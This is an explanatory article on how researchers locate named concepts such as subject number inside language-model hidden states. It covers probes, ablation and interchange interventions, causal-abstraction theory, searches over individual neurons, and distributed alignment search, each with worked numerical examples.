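# Locating human-specified concepts in model representations through interventions

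## Concepts, representations and two kinds of intervention

A neural network turns an input into an output using long lists of numbers, and training determines what those numbers represent. One way to study them starts with a property that people already have a name for, such as whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, or whether a statement is true. Researchers look for the part of the numbers that represents the property, change that part, and observe what the network does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this approach concept-based interpretability. They contrast it with reverse engineering, in which researchers first split a network into parts and then work out what each part does. The concept-based approach can find only the concepts researchers think to look for, and it needs a definition of each concept precise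 enough to label examples.

A human-specified concept is a property that a person names and treats as a variable with values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses "concept" more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units that people have no words for. Networks may well contain many of these unnamed concepts, but nobody can label data for a concept without a name.

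Subject number is a good running example because it has two values, singular and plural, and determines the form of the verb in English ("the key is", "the keys are"). *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) hides the verb in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and compares the probabilities that the language model BERT gives to "is" and "are". The noun nearest the verb, "teachers", is plural, so a model that matched the verb to it would wrongly choose "are".

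### Hidden states and candidate units

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called the hidden state, whose entries are called activations. The base version of BERT has twelve layers and 768 activations in each hidden state, so a sentence of eight tokens yields 12 × 8 × 768, or 73,728, activations. To find where the model represents subject number, researchers must choose a layer, a position and a place within the vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the hidden state at a given layer is roughly a running total of the earlier layers' outputs.

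The unit is the part of the hidden state that a researcher proposes as the representation of the concept. Suppose a hidden state has only three entries, h = (3, 1, 2).

- A neuron is one entry. The second neuron here has the value 1.
- A set of neurons is several entries taken together, such as the first and third, with values (3, 2).
- A direction is a weighted sum of entries. With weights v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the value of h along v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6.
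- A subspace takes in several directions at once. The plane through v and the third axis is one, and h has the coordinates (2.6, 2) in it.

If the toy network encoded subject number along v, with positive values for plural, no single neuron's value would be enough to tell whether the subject was plural. For example, a first entry of 3 would indicate a plural subject if the second entry were 1, but a singular one if the second entry were −4, because the weighted sum would then be −1.4.

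*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that the choice of unit determines what kind of search is possible. Researchers can test neurons one at a time, running the network once for each. Sets of neurons are also finite in number, but a vector of n neurons has 2ⁿ of them. For 768 neurons, that is a 232-digit number, far too many to test one by one. Directions form a continuum, so researchers have to find them by optimisation, which adds fitted weights that introduce their own errors.

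Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, the running total that passes between transformer layers, nothing makes the individual entries special, so there is no particular reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them. Much of the field works instead from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces.

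### Why reading a concept out does not show that the network uses it

The simplest way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's value from the hidden state. For subject number, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, stores the hidden states from one layer and position, labels each one singular or plural, and fits the classifier. High accuracy on new sentences shows that number is decodable at that layer and position. If the probe is linear, its weights also give a candidate direction for the concept.

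A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers. The probe may also detect something correlated with the concept or, if it is flexible enough, compute the concept itself rather than read it from the representation. To guard against an overly flexible probe, researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. This subtraction cannot show which information later layers use, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by intervention.

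In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on which bracket opened last. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden state, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. But removing the depth direction did not change accuracy. Blocking the attention link (the channel through which one position uses information from another) from the closing bracket to its opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

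These models had two layers and one attention head each, and further tests in the same paper indicate that the depth and distance directions help compute where attention goes. It is therefore safer to conclude that the output does not depend on the direction the probe found, at the place where the experimenters removed it, than to conclude that the models do not use that direction at all.

### Changing the hidden state

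An activation intervention changes a trained network's hidden state while the network runs. Four kinds come up repeatedly, and in the toy example each changes only the component of h along v.

| Intervention | Value along v | New hidden state | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating: remove the value | 2.6 → 0 | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | Whether the output depends on the information here |
| Setting: impose a chosen value | 2.6 → −2 | (0.24, −2.68, 2) | Whether that value brings about the matching output |
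| Swapping: copy the value from another input | 2.6 → −2.2 | (0.12, −2.84, 2) | Whether the output follows the other input's concept |
| Steering: add a fixed amount | 2.6 → −1.4 | (0.6, −2.2, 2) | Whether a push along v shifts the output |

Ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v when v has length 1, and the other three interventions differ only in how much of v they add or subtract. To swap subject number, a researcher runs the model on "the keys" and records the value along v, then runs it on "the key" and replaces the value along v with the recorded one. This is the simplest interchange intervention. Researchers usually measure the result by the indirect effect, which is a score of the output, such as the probability of "is", before the change minus the same score after it.

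Hao and Linzen's experiment combines several of these operations. They trained a linear probe for grammatical number on BERT's hidden states at the subject and took its weights as the first direction. They then removed that direction from the data and trained another probe, repeating this until they had eight directions. To intervene, they subtracted α times the hidden state's component in the subspace spanned by these directions. Setting α = 1 removes the component, which is an ablation. Setting α = 2 reverses the component's sign, which should turn singular into plural.

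The strongest results came at α = 5. BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time before the intervention, and the wrong verb 84.6% of the time after every position was changed at layer 8. Only removing information about grammatical number would have left accuracy near 50%, so the intervention had encoded the opposite number. Changing only the subject's position reduced accuracy to 57.5%. When another word also indicates the subject's number, as "admires" does in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", BERT spreads the information over several positions.

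Hao and Linzen also applied the change to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same operation along eight random dimensions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average. This is good evidence that the subspace carries number and little else. However, α = 5 may move the values further than any ordinary sentence would, because they end up four times as far out on the opposite side as they began.

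*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods push hidden states away from those the network produces on its own. Such states can activate pathways that are inactive in normal operation, so that an experiment appears to confirm a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

Ablation results are also hard to interpret, because accuracy may survive if the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, and may fall because of damage that any removal would have done. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced the removal test for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), therefore compared it with a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the procedure as four checks. The information must be present, removing it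 must lower performance, the drop must be larger than the one from removing the same amount of random information, and putting the information back must restore performance.

### Three rungs of causal evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a three-rung ladder: association (roughly, seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language model research in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their worked example is refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

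On the rung of association, a researcher records a layer's hidden states for many prompts and tests whether the hidden state h predicts refusal y (whether p(y | h) differs from p(y)). If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might respond to violent vocabulary and drive both the hidden state and the refusal by separate routes.

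Intervention removes that ambiguity. The researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal, where "do" means that the researcher set the value. A difference shows that intervening at this place changes refusal under the test conditions. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways may work equally well, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

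A counterfactual question is about a single event. For example, if a model complied with a harmful prompt, we can ask what change to its hidden state would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run, but extending it to other inputs requires a structural model, which is an explicit account of which variables cause which and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

Unlike a patient, a network can be run twice from the same starting point, so the effect of a specified edit on a specified prompt is easy to check. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to check. For example, rerunning a model can't show what it would have written if it had taken a request to be harmless until someone has established which part of the hidden state represents harmlessness.

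*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one rung leave questions on the higher rungs undetermined, no matter how much data there is. To answer those questions, a researcher needs either new experiments or assumptions about the causal structure.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They had to assign rungs to everyday verbs such as "encodes", which some writers use loosely, so the figure counts ambiguous claims rather than false ones.

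### Interventions on the concepts behind the data

"Intervention" has a second meaning in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the hidden causes of data. The field assumes that a set of underlying variables, the concepts, produces observations through some unknown process. A concept intervention changes one or more of these variables, and the learner is given only the new dataset that results.

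An environment is a dataset gathered under one condition. For example, one environment might be a collection of ordinary English sentences, and another a collection produced by the same process except that every subject is forced to be plural. The environments in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) arise in this way, from interventions that hold some of the hidden variables at constant values while the process that turns variables into observations stays the same.

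Extra environments matter because a single dataset usually fits too many explanations. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, study the linear case, in which an unknown matrix B maps d hidden variables Z to observations X, so X = BZ. For any invertible matrix M, X also equals (BM⁻¹)(MZ), so without further constraints the mixed variables MZ fit the data exactly as well as Z. If the true variables were number and tense, "number plus tense" and "number minus tense" would fit equally well. A dataset in which number changed but tense did not would help distinguish these descriptions.

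An answer is identifiable when the available data determine it, up to stated harmless changes. These are usually changes in the order or scale of the variables. For example, it doesn't matter whether grammatical number is recovered as the first variable or the second, or in which units. Mixing number and tense in one variable is not harmless, because a researcher who changed that variable would change both.

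Theorems in this field give the number of environments that is enough to identify the hidden variables. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen and colleagues show that three are enough for two hidden variables: one with no intervention, and one for each variable in which a perfect intervention cuts that variable off from its usual causes. When each intervention may change several variables at once, Lee and colleagues prove that in their linear setting, under conditions on how the interventions overlap, the number of environments needs to grow only with the logarithm of d, the number of hidden variables.

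Neither result establishes how many times a researcher must edit BERT's hidden states to find subject number. One concept intervention supplies a whole dataset, perhaps thousands of sentences, whereas one activation intervention alters a single run of a trained network. Most theorems that count interventions concern concept interventions, while most experiments on language models use activation interventions.

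Researchers can combine the two lines of work by treating hidden states as the observations and asking which concepts those states determine, given text in which the concepts vary. Joshi and colleagues point out that the concepts must vary enough for this to work. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, the method recovers neither separately.

Anyone who wants to locate a named concept therefore faces three questions. The first is how to find the neuron, direction or subspace that carries it. The second is how many interventions the search requires, and of which kind. The third is what one must assume, in order to trust the answer, about how networks encode concepts and whether one concept can change while another stays fixed.

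## Finding single neurons that carry a concept

Neurons are the simplest units to search because the network's architecture already defines the candidates. To look for subject number, a researcher labels sentences singular or plural, as for a probe, but scores each neuron by how well its activation alone separates the two groups. The researcher then ablates the highest-scoring neurons, or sets them to their usual value for the other group, and measures how much the probabilities of "is" and "are" change. The scoring step amounts to a probe with one input, so it only selects which neurons to test by intervention.

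Researchers often score a neuron by average precision. Suppose three of six sentences have plural subjects, and sorting the sentences by the neuron's activation, highest first, gives plural, plural, singular, plural, singular, singular. At each plural, the researcher computes the share of sentences so far that are plural, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The neuron's score is the average of these shares, about 0.92. A neuron that ranked every plural above every singular would score 1, and on a large set an unrelated neuron would score close to the overall share of plurals.

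In language models, "neuron" usually means an entry in the intermediate vector of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block of each transformer layer that processes one token position at a time. The MLP expands the hidden state into this longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and projects the result back into the residual stream. Because the function acts on entries separately, there is some reason to expect training to align concepts with single MLP neurons. That reason doesn't apply to the entries of the residual stream.

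### GAN dissection

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) carried out the whole search on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic images. It treated each channel of a convolutional layer as a neuron. A channel produces a small grid of activations that covers the image, so it can be active where there is a tree and inactive elsewhere.

A separate segmentation model labeled the pixels in each generated image that showed a tree, a table or another object. Bau and colleagues enlarged each channel's grid to the size of the image and marked the pixels where its activation passed a threshold. They then divided the number of pixels that were both marked and part of the object by the number that were either. If 100 pixels are marked, 80 show trees, and 45 are in both groups, the score is 45/135, or 0.33.

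One channel in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, across tables of different colours, materials and shapes. In that layer, 31 of 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas. Channels matched objects best in the middle layers, 4 to 7 of 14. Channels in the first layer matched almost nothing, and those from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

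To test whether a set of channels causes an object to appear in an image, Bau and colleagues forced those channels to zero in one version of the image and to a fixed high value in another. The average causal effect is the amount of the object in the second version minus the amount in the first. Objects tended to depend on more than one channel, so the researchers had to search for the best set.

To do this, they gave each channel a strength α between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the channel unchanged and 1 applies the full intervention. Gradient descent adjusted all the strengths together to increase the causal effect, while a penalty kept them small. In a generator of church scenes, ablating more of the channels with the highest strengths removed more of the trees and left the buildings intact. The same channels worked for every image. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep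 Network* (2020), Bau and colleagues further measured the effects of sets of channels and extended the method to image classifiers.

### Expert neurons in language models

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used the scoring step in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* to study how language models organise everyday concepts. Their approach is also known as ExpertLens. For each concept, such as "cat", they had a language model write 400 sentences containing it, and they drew 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They called a neuron an expert on the concept if its average precision passed a threshold, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. An unrelated neuron would score about 0.29 on this mix of sentences, so even the lowest threshold is above chance.

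They applied this to Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. For each pair, they measured the overlap between the two sets of experts as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. At a threshold of 0.5, this overlap correlated with the human ratings at 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 in the three models. Agreement between people was 0.84, while the best correlation from the models' word embeddings was 0.25.

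Broader and narrower concepts also shared experts. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were experts on all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts on "animal". The figure ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports across ten such groups, and the baselines were all below 15%.

These results are based on activation patterns. Fedzechkina and colleagues took their scoring method from earlier steering work, in which changing the expert neurons pushed generated text towards the concept, but their own comparisons do not show that Pythia's "cat" experts are necessary for it to write about cats. The loosest threshold also gave the best match with human ratings, partly because strict thresholds leave smaller models with few experts to compare. Even so, the evidence favours large sets of moderately selective neurons over a few dedicated ones.

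### Why researchers cannot test every set

Testing neurons one at a time is now feasible even in fairly large models. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how the language model Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" once with each of its 442,368 MLP neurons pushed up and once with it pushed down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, according to labels from another AI model.

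There are far more sets of neurons than single neurons. The same model has about 98 billion pairs of MLP neurons, and the number of possible sets, 2 to the power 442,368, has more than 133,000 digits. Fixing the set size in advance doesn't help much, because a layer with 512 channels, like those Bau and colleagues studied, has about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20.

Researchers often can't avoid this problem by testing neurons one at a time, because the effect of ablating a set often differs from the sum of its members' effects. Suppose two neurons each have the value 1 when the subject is plural, and the network writes "are" whenever their sum is above 0.5. Ablating either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the network still writes "are" and a one-at-a-time search would reject both neurons, even though ablating them together removes the plural verb.

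Practical methods therefore use shortcuts, most commonly gradients. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a neuron's activation changes, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by the planned change in its activation estimates the effect. The estimate is accurate for small changes, but it ignores curvature and interactions between neurons.

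### Distributed Sparse Interventions

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, start from the gradient estimate and then correct it. Their "neurons" are in the outputs of attention heads, which move information between token positions, rather than in the MLPs. For a task such as translating English words into French, they run the model on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none, and record the average difference in each neuron's activation. They pick the neurons where, according to the gradient, applying this difference should help most. They then apply the changes, recompute the estimates in the altered network, and adjust which neurons they change and how strongly, for up to 50 rounds.

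They tested the method on 12 tasks in three models. In six of the tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the answer does not appear in the prompt. The average accuracy on these six tasks without worked examples was as follows:

| Intervention | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| One vector added to the residual stream, at the best layer | 0.57 | 0.33 | not tested |
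| 64 neurons from the first gradient estimate | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 64 neurons after refinement | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

On the six tasks where the answer does appear in the prompt, 64 refined neurons reached 0.96 to 0.98. The gap between the last two rows of the table shows how much worse the simple estimate does because it ignores interactions. In one test on Llama, some neurons with the highest predicted benefit lowered the score of the correct answer. Spreading the neurons over several layers helped most for sets smaller than 64, while neurons from a single layer were enough for sets of 64 or more.

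Ernst and colleagues also tested concepts rather than tasks, steering free-form writing towards 500 described concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. An AI judge gave each response a combined score from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared, how fluent the text was and how well it followed the instruction. Changing 1,024 neurons worked about as well as recent methods that change the whole hidden state, and changing 64 matched some older methods of that kind.

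Ernst and colleagues examined sets of 256 neurons for 150 text concepts that scored above 0.75 in the larger model. Most of these neurons lay in the later-middle and late layers, and almost none lay in the first third of the model. Sets for related concepts overlapped more than sets for unrelated ones. But although the concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to subject matter, 81 neurons each appeared in over 80% of the sets, and together they made up at least a quarter of each set on average. These shared neurons probably help express whatever concept is being steered. A set of neurons that can induce a concept may therefore include many that don't represent it.

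### Subject number in about 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that carry subject number, the running example. They used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" in four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs per pattern for choosing neurons and 40 for testing. They ranked the MLP neurons by a gradient estimate, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages.

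Their measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They compare m when only the chosen neurons work normally with m for the intact model and with m when every neuron is averaged out:

faithfulness = (m_chosen − m_none) / (m_intact − m_none)

If m were 3.8 with only the chosen neurons intact, 4 with all neurons intact and 0 with none intact, faithfulness would be 0.95. A companion measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces m_chosen with the value of m when only the chosen neurons are averaged out. A completeness near 0 means that the remaining neurons can't produce the right verb on their own.

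About 200 neurons came close to the ideal values of 1 and 0, counting the same neuron separately at each token position. This is stronger evidence than a simple ablation because it also rules out a second copy of the information among the other MLP neurons. Sets of entries from the MLP's output vector had to be about 100 times larger, which fits the idea that training favours the entries to which the nonlinear function applies. However, the experiment covers only short template sentences, and some of the 200 neurons may represent the coming verb form rather than the number of the subject.

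### The dispute over whether neurons mix concepts

A search for the neurons of one concept works best if different concepts occupy different neurons. If a neuron responds to both plural subjects and the past tense, for example, changing it to alter number may also alter tense. This is part of the wider question of whether concepts can be separated. Experts shared between related concepts, such as "dog" and "animal", are less of a problem than neurons that combine unrelated ones.

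The standard view is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they "respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs" (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular.

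A neuron can respond to several concepts even without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network with three neurons encodes number along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and tense along (−0.8, 0.6, 0). These directions are perpendicular, and three neurons are more than enough to represent two concepts separately, yet the first two neurons each respond to both.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence, some of which he had helped to find. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The paper treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate pole, so a neuron that can be both positive and negative has two. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. According to *Media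 Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now attributes the cat-and-car neuron's behaviour to a V shape common to cats and cars.

The 90% estimate is based on activation patterns, which auditors used to judge what made the neurons fire. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor could call this one theme or several, and a researcher looking for neurons that represent steam engines might well call it a mixture.

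The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does use interventions. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This shows that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strongest activations, but not that each neuron has one meaning. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

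The result also looks less clear-cut in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher may therefore have many more neurons to sort through in a larger model, even if it needs a smaller fraction of them.

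In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined how neurons affect the model's output. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still contribute the same thing each time. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

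The study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. It examines what each neuron adds to the output and tests its hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, so its evidence includes more than activation patterns. It also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

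The 90% and the 1% therefore measure different things, and neither contradicts the observation that neurons fire on varied inputs. For a researcher with a concept in mind, it matters whether the concept describes the model's input or its output. The John neuron would be a poor detector of text about password cracking, but a good place to intervene on whether the model writes "John". Shone and Dunlap report a similar pattern in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The neurons they selected steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

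Some researchers are unconvinced by Cammarata's broader claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile parts of the two views. Linsefors expects the residual stream to use something like superposition, because it needs to compress information far more, but expects MLP neurons to avoid it, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, it makes sense to search for a concept neuron by neuron inside the MLP, but finding one in the residual stream requires searching over directions, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does.

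## Finding directions and subspaces by swapping activations

Directions form a continuum, so searching over them requires a score for any candidate direction and a smooth version of that score that gradient descent can optimize. Researchers get both by swapping activations between two inputs and comparing the model's output with a prediction.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The prediction comes from an algorithm that the researcher writes in advance. For subject number, the algorithm could read the subject, set a single variable N to singular or plural, and output "is" or "are" to match. The researcher hypothesizes that some part of the network's hidden state plays the role of N.

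To test it, the researcher takes a base input, "the key", and a source input, "the keys". The algorithm runs on the base with N set to its value for the source, so it outputs "are". The network also runs on the base, but with the chosen part of its hidden state set to its value for the source, which is called an interchange intervention. If the network now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", it matches the algorithm on this pair. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two match.

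When the algorithm has more than one variable, it can predict that swapping one of them will produce an answer that is correct for neither input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from addition. The base is 17 + 25, where the units digits sum to 12, so the algorithm carries a one. The source is 30 + 47, which has no carry. Swapping only the carry should change the base's answer from 42 to 32, whereas copying the source's whole answer would give 77.

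If the network and the algorithm agreed under every possible intervention, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as an equation, in which τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables:

τ(network on x, with I set to i) = algorithm on τ(x), with τ(I set to i)

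In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. This has to hold for every input x and every setting i of the network's variables I, which nobody can check in a large network. IIA is a practical substitute that covers only interchange interventions and gives a partial score when the match is imperfect.

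Interchange interventions have the advantage of using values the network itself produces, instead of zeros or arbitrary constants. However, the combined hidden state may still be one that no input would produce.

### A network whose neurons mix two variables

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the choice of coordinates matters. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output true only when both are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and a positive output counts as true:

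h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

| Input [x₁, x₂] | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The obvious algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, and returns true if both are true. Swapping activations shows that the network's first neuron, h₁, does not exactly play the role of V₁. In this example, the base is [0, 1] and the source is [1, 1]. The algorithm gets V₁ = true from the source and keeps V₂ = true from the base, so it returns true. The network gets h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94 from the base, so its output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false.

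The guess fails because each neuron carries some of both inputs. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees separates them:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

These coordinates equal x₁ and x₂. In them, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating this back to the neurons gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is then 0.08, which counts as true, as the algorithm predicts.

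There are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. The network's output matches the algorithm's on all 16 pairs when y₁ is swapped, and on 15 when h₁ is swapped, for an IIA of 94%. The wrong alignment, h₁, scores this well partly because the algorithm's answer is false for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline, and a good test needs many pairs on which rival hypotheses predict different answers.

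### How distributed alignment search works

In the small network, the right rotation is known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns the rotation by gradient descent.

1. The researcher writes an algorithm, picks one of its variables, and chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
2. The researcher builds counterfactual pairs. Each consists of a base, a source and a label, which is the algorithm's output for the base when the variable takes its value from the source.
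3. The search starts from a random orthogonal matrix R, which rotates a hidden state without stretching it.
4. The network computes the hidden states h_b and h_s for the base and the source. DAS rotates both, copies k coordinates of Rh_s into Rh_b, rotates the result back with R⁻¹, and lets the network finish its run from there.
5. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the label, which is high when the network gives the label a low probability. Gradient descent changes R to reduce the loss and leaves the network's own weights alone.
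6. The researcher computes the IIA on new pairs that played no part in the training.

If k is 1, the search yields a single direction a of length 1, and the swap in step 4 simplifies to h_b + ((h_s − h_b)·a)a. This is the same swap along a direction as in the simplest interchange intervention, but DAS adds a way to find the direction.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used one-dimensional DAS to look for subject number in four language models (*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*). They used pairs such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and trained a direction at every layer and every position in the template. Instead of measuring IIA, they compared how much a swap raised the probability of the source's verb with how much it lowered the probability of the base's verb. The effective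 directions were at early positions in the early layers and at the final position in the later layers, so the number information apparently moves along the sentence towards the verb.

A direction learned in one language also changed verb agreement in others, especially those with similar syntax. It had significantly less effect when unrelated words such as "dog" and "run" replaced the two verb forms. This makes it unlikely that the swap just copies whatever distinguishes the two sentences.

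### Two perfect scores with different explanations

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two tasks and found an alignment with an IIA of 100% in both. In the first task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the objects are equal within both pairs or within neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the objects in the left pair are equal and another for the right pair.

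DAS found a perfect alignment in the first layer of a small network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight dimensions for each variable. With two dimensions each, it scored 97%. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60%, and replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment of whole neurons gave 73%. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, never scored above 55%.

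The second task used a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", because every taxi is a car. Negating both sentences reverses the implication. The algorithm has a variable for whether one word entails the other and a variable for negation. DAS aligned both variables perfectly at layer 9, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each.

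These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Overfitting is unlikely in the first task, where 640,000 pairs were used to fit a small matrix. It is more of a concern in BERT, where the matrix had about 590,000 entries and the training sets had 10,000 to 24,000 pairs.

Geiger and colleagues then froze the first rotation and trained a second one within the entailment subspace to find a part that carried the identity of a single word. The second rotation reached an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace therefore held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than a representation of entailment itself. In the equality network, the same procedure gave about 50%, which is chance, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

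The swap could not distinguish these cases at first because copying both words also copies the relation between them. The same problem can arise with subject number. If a subspace carried the noun "keys" and later layers derived the number from the noun, swapping the subspace would change the verb just as swapping a dedicated number variable would. Perfect IIA shows that the subspace determines the concept's effect on the output, but the subspace may contain more than the concept.

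### Learning the size of the subspace

In DAS, the researcher must choose k. For a hidden state with 1,024 dimensions, a thorough search would require training one alignment for each k from 1 to 1,024. In practice, researchers try a few values and may miss the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation.

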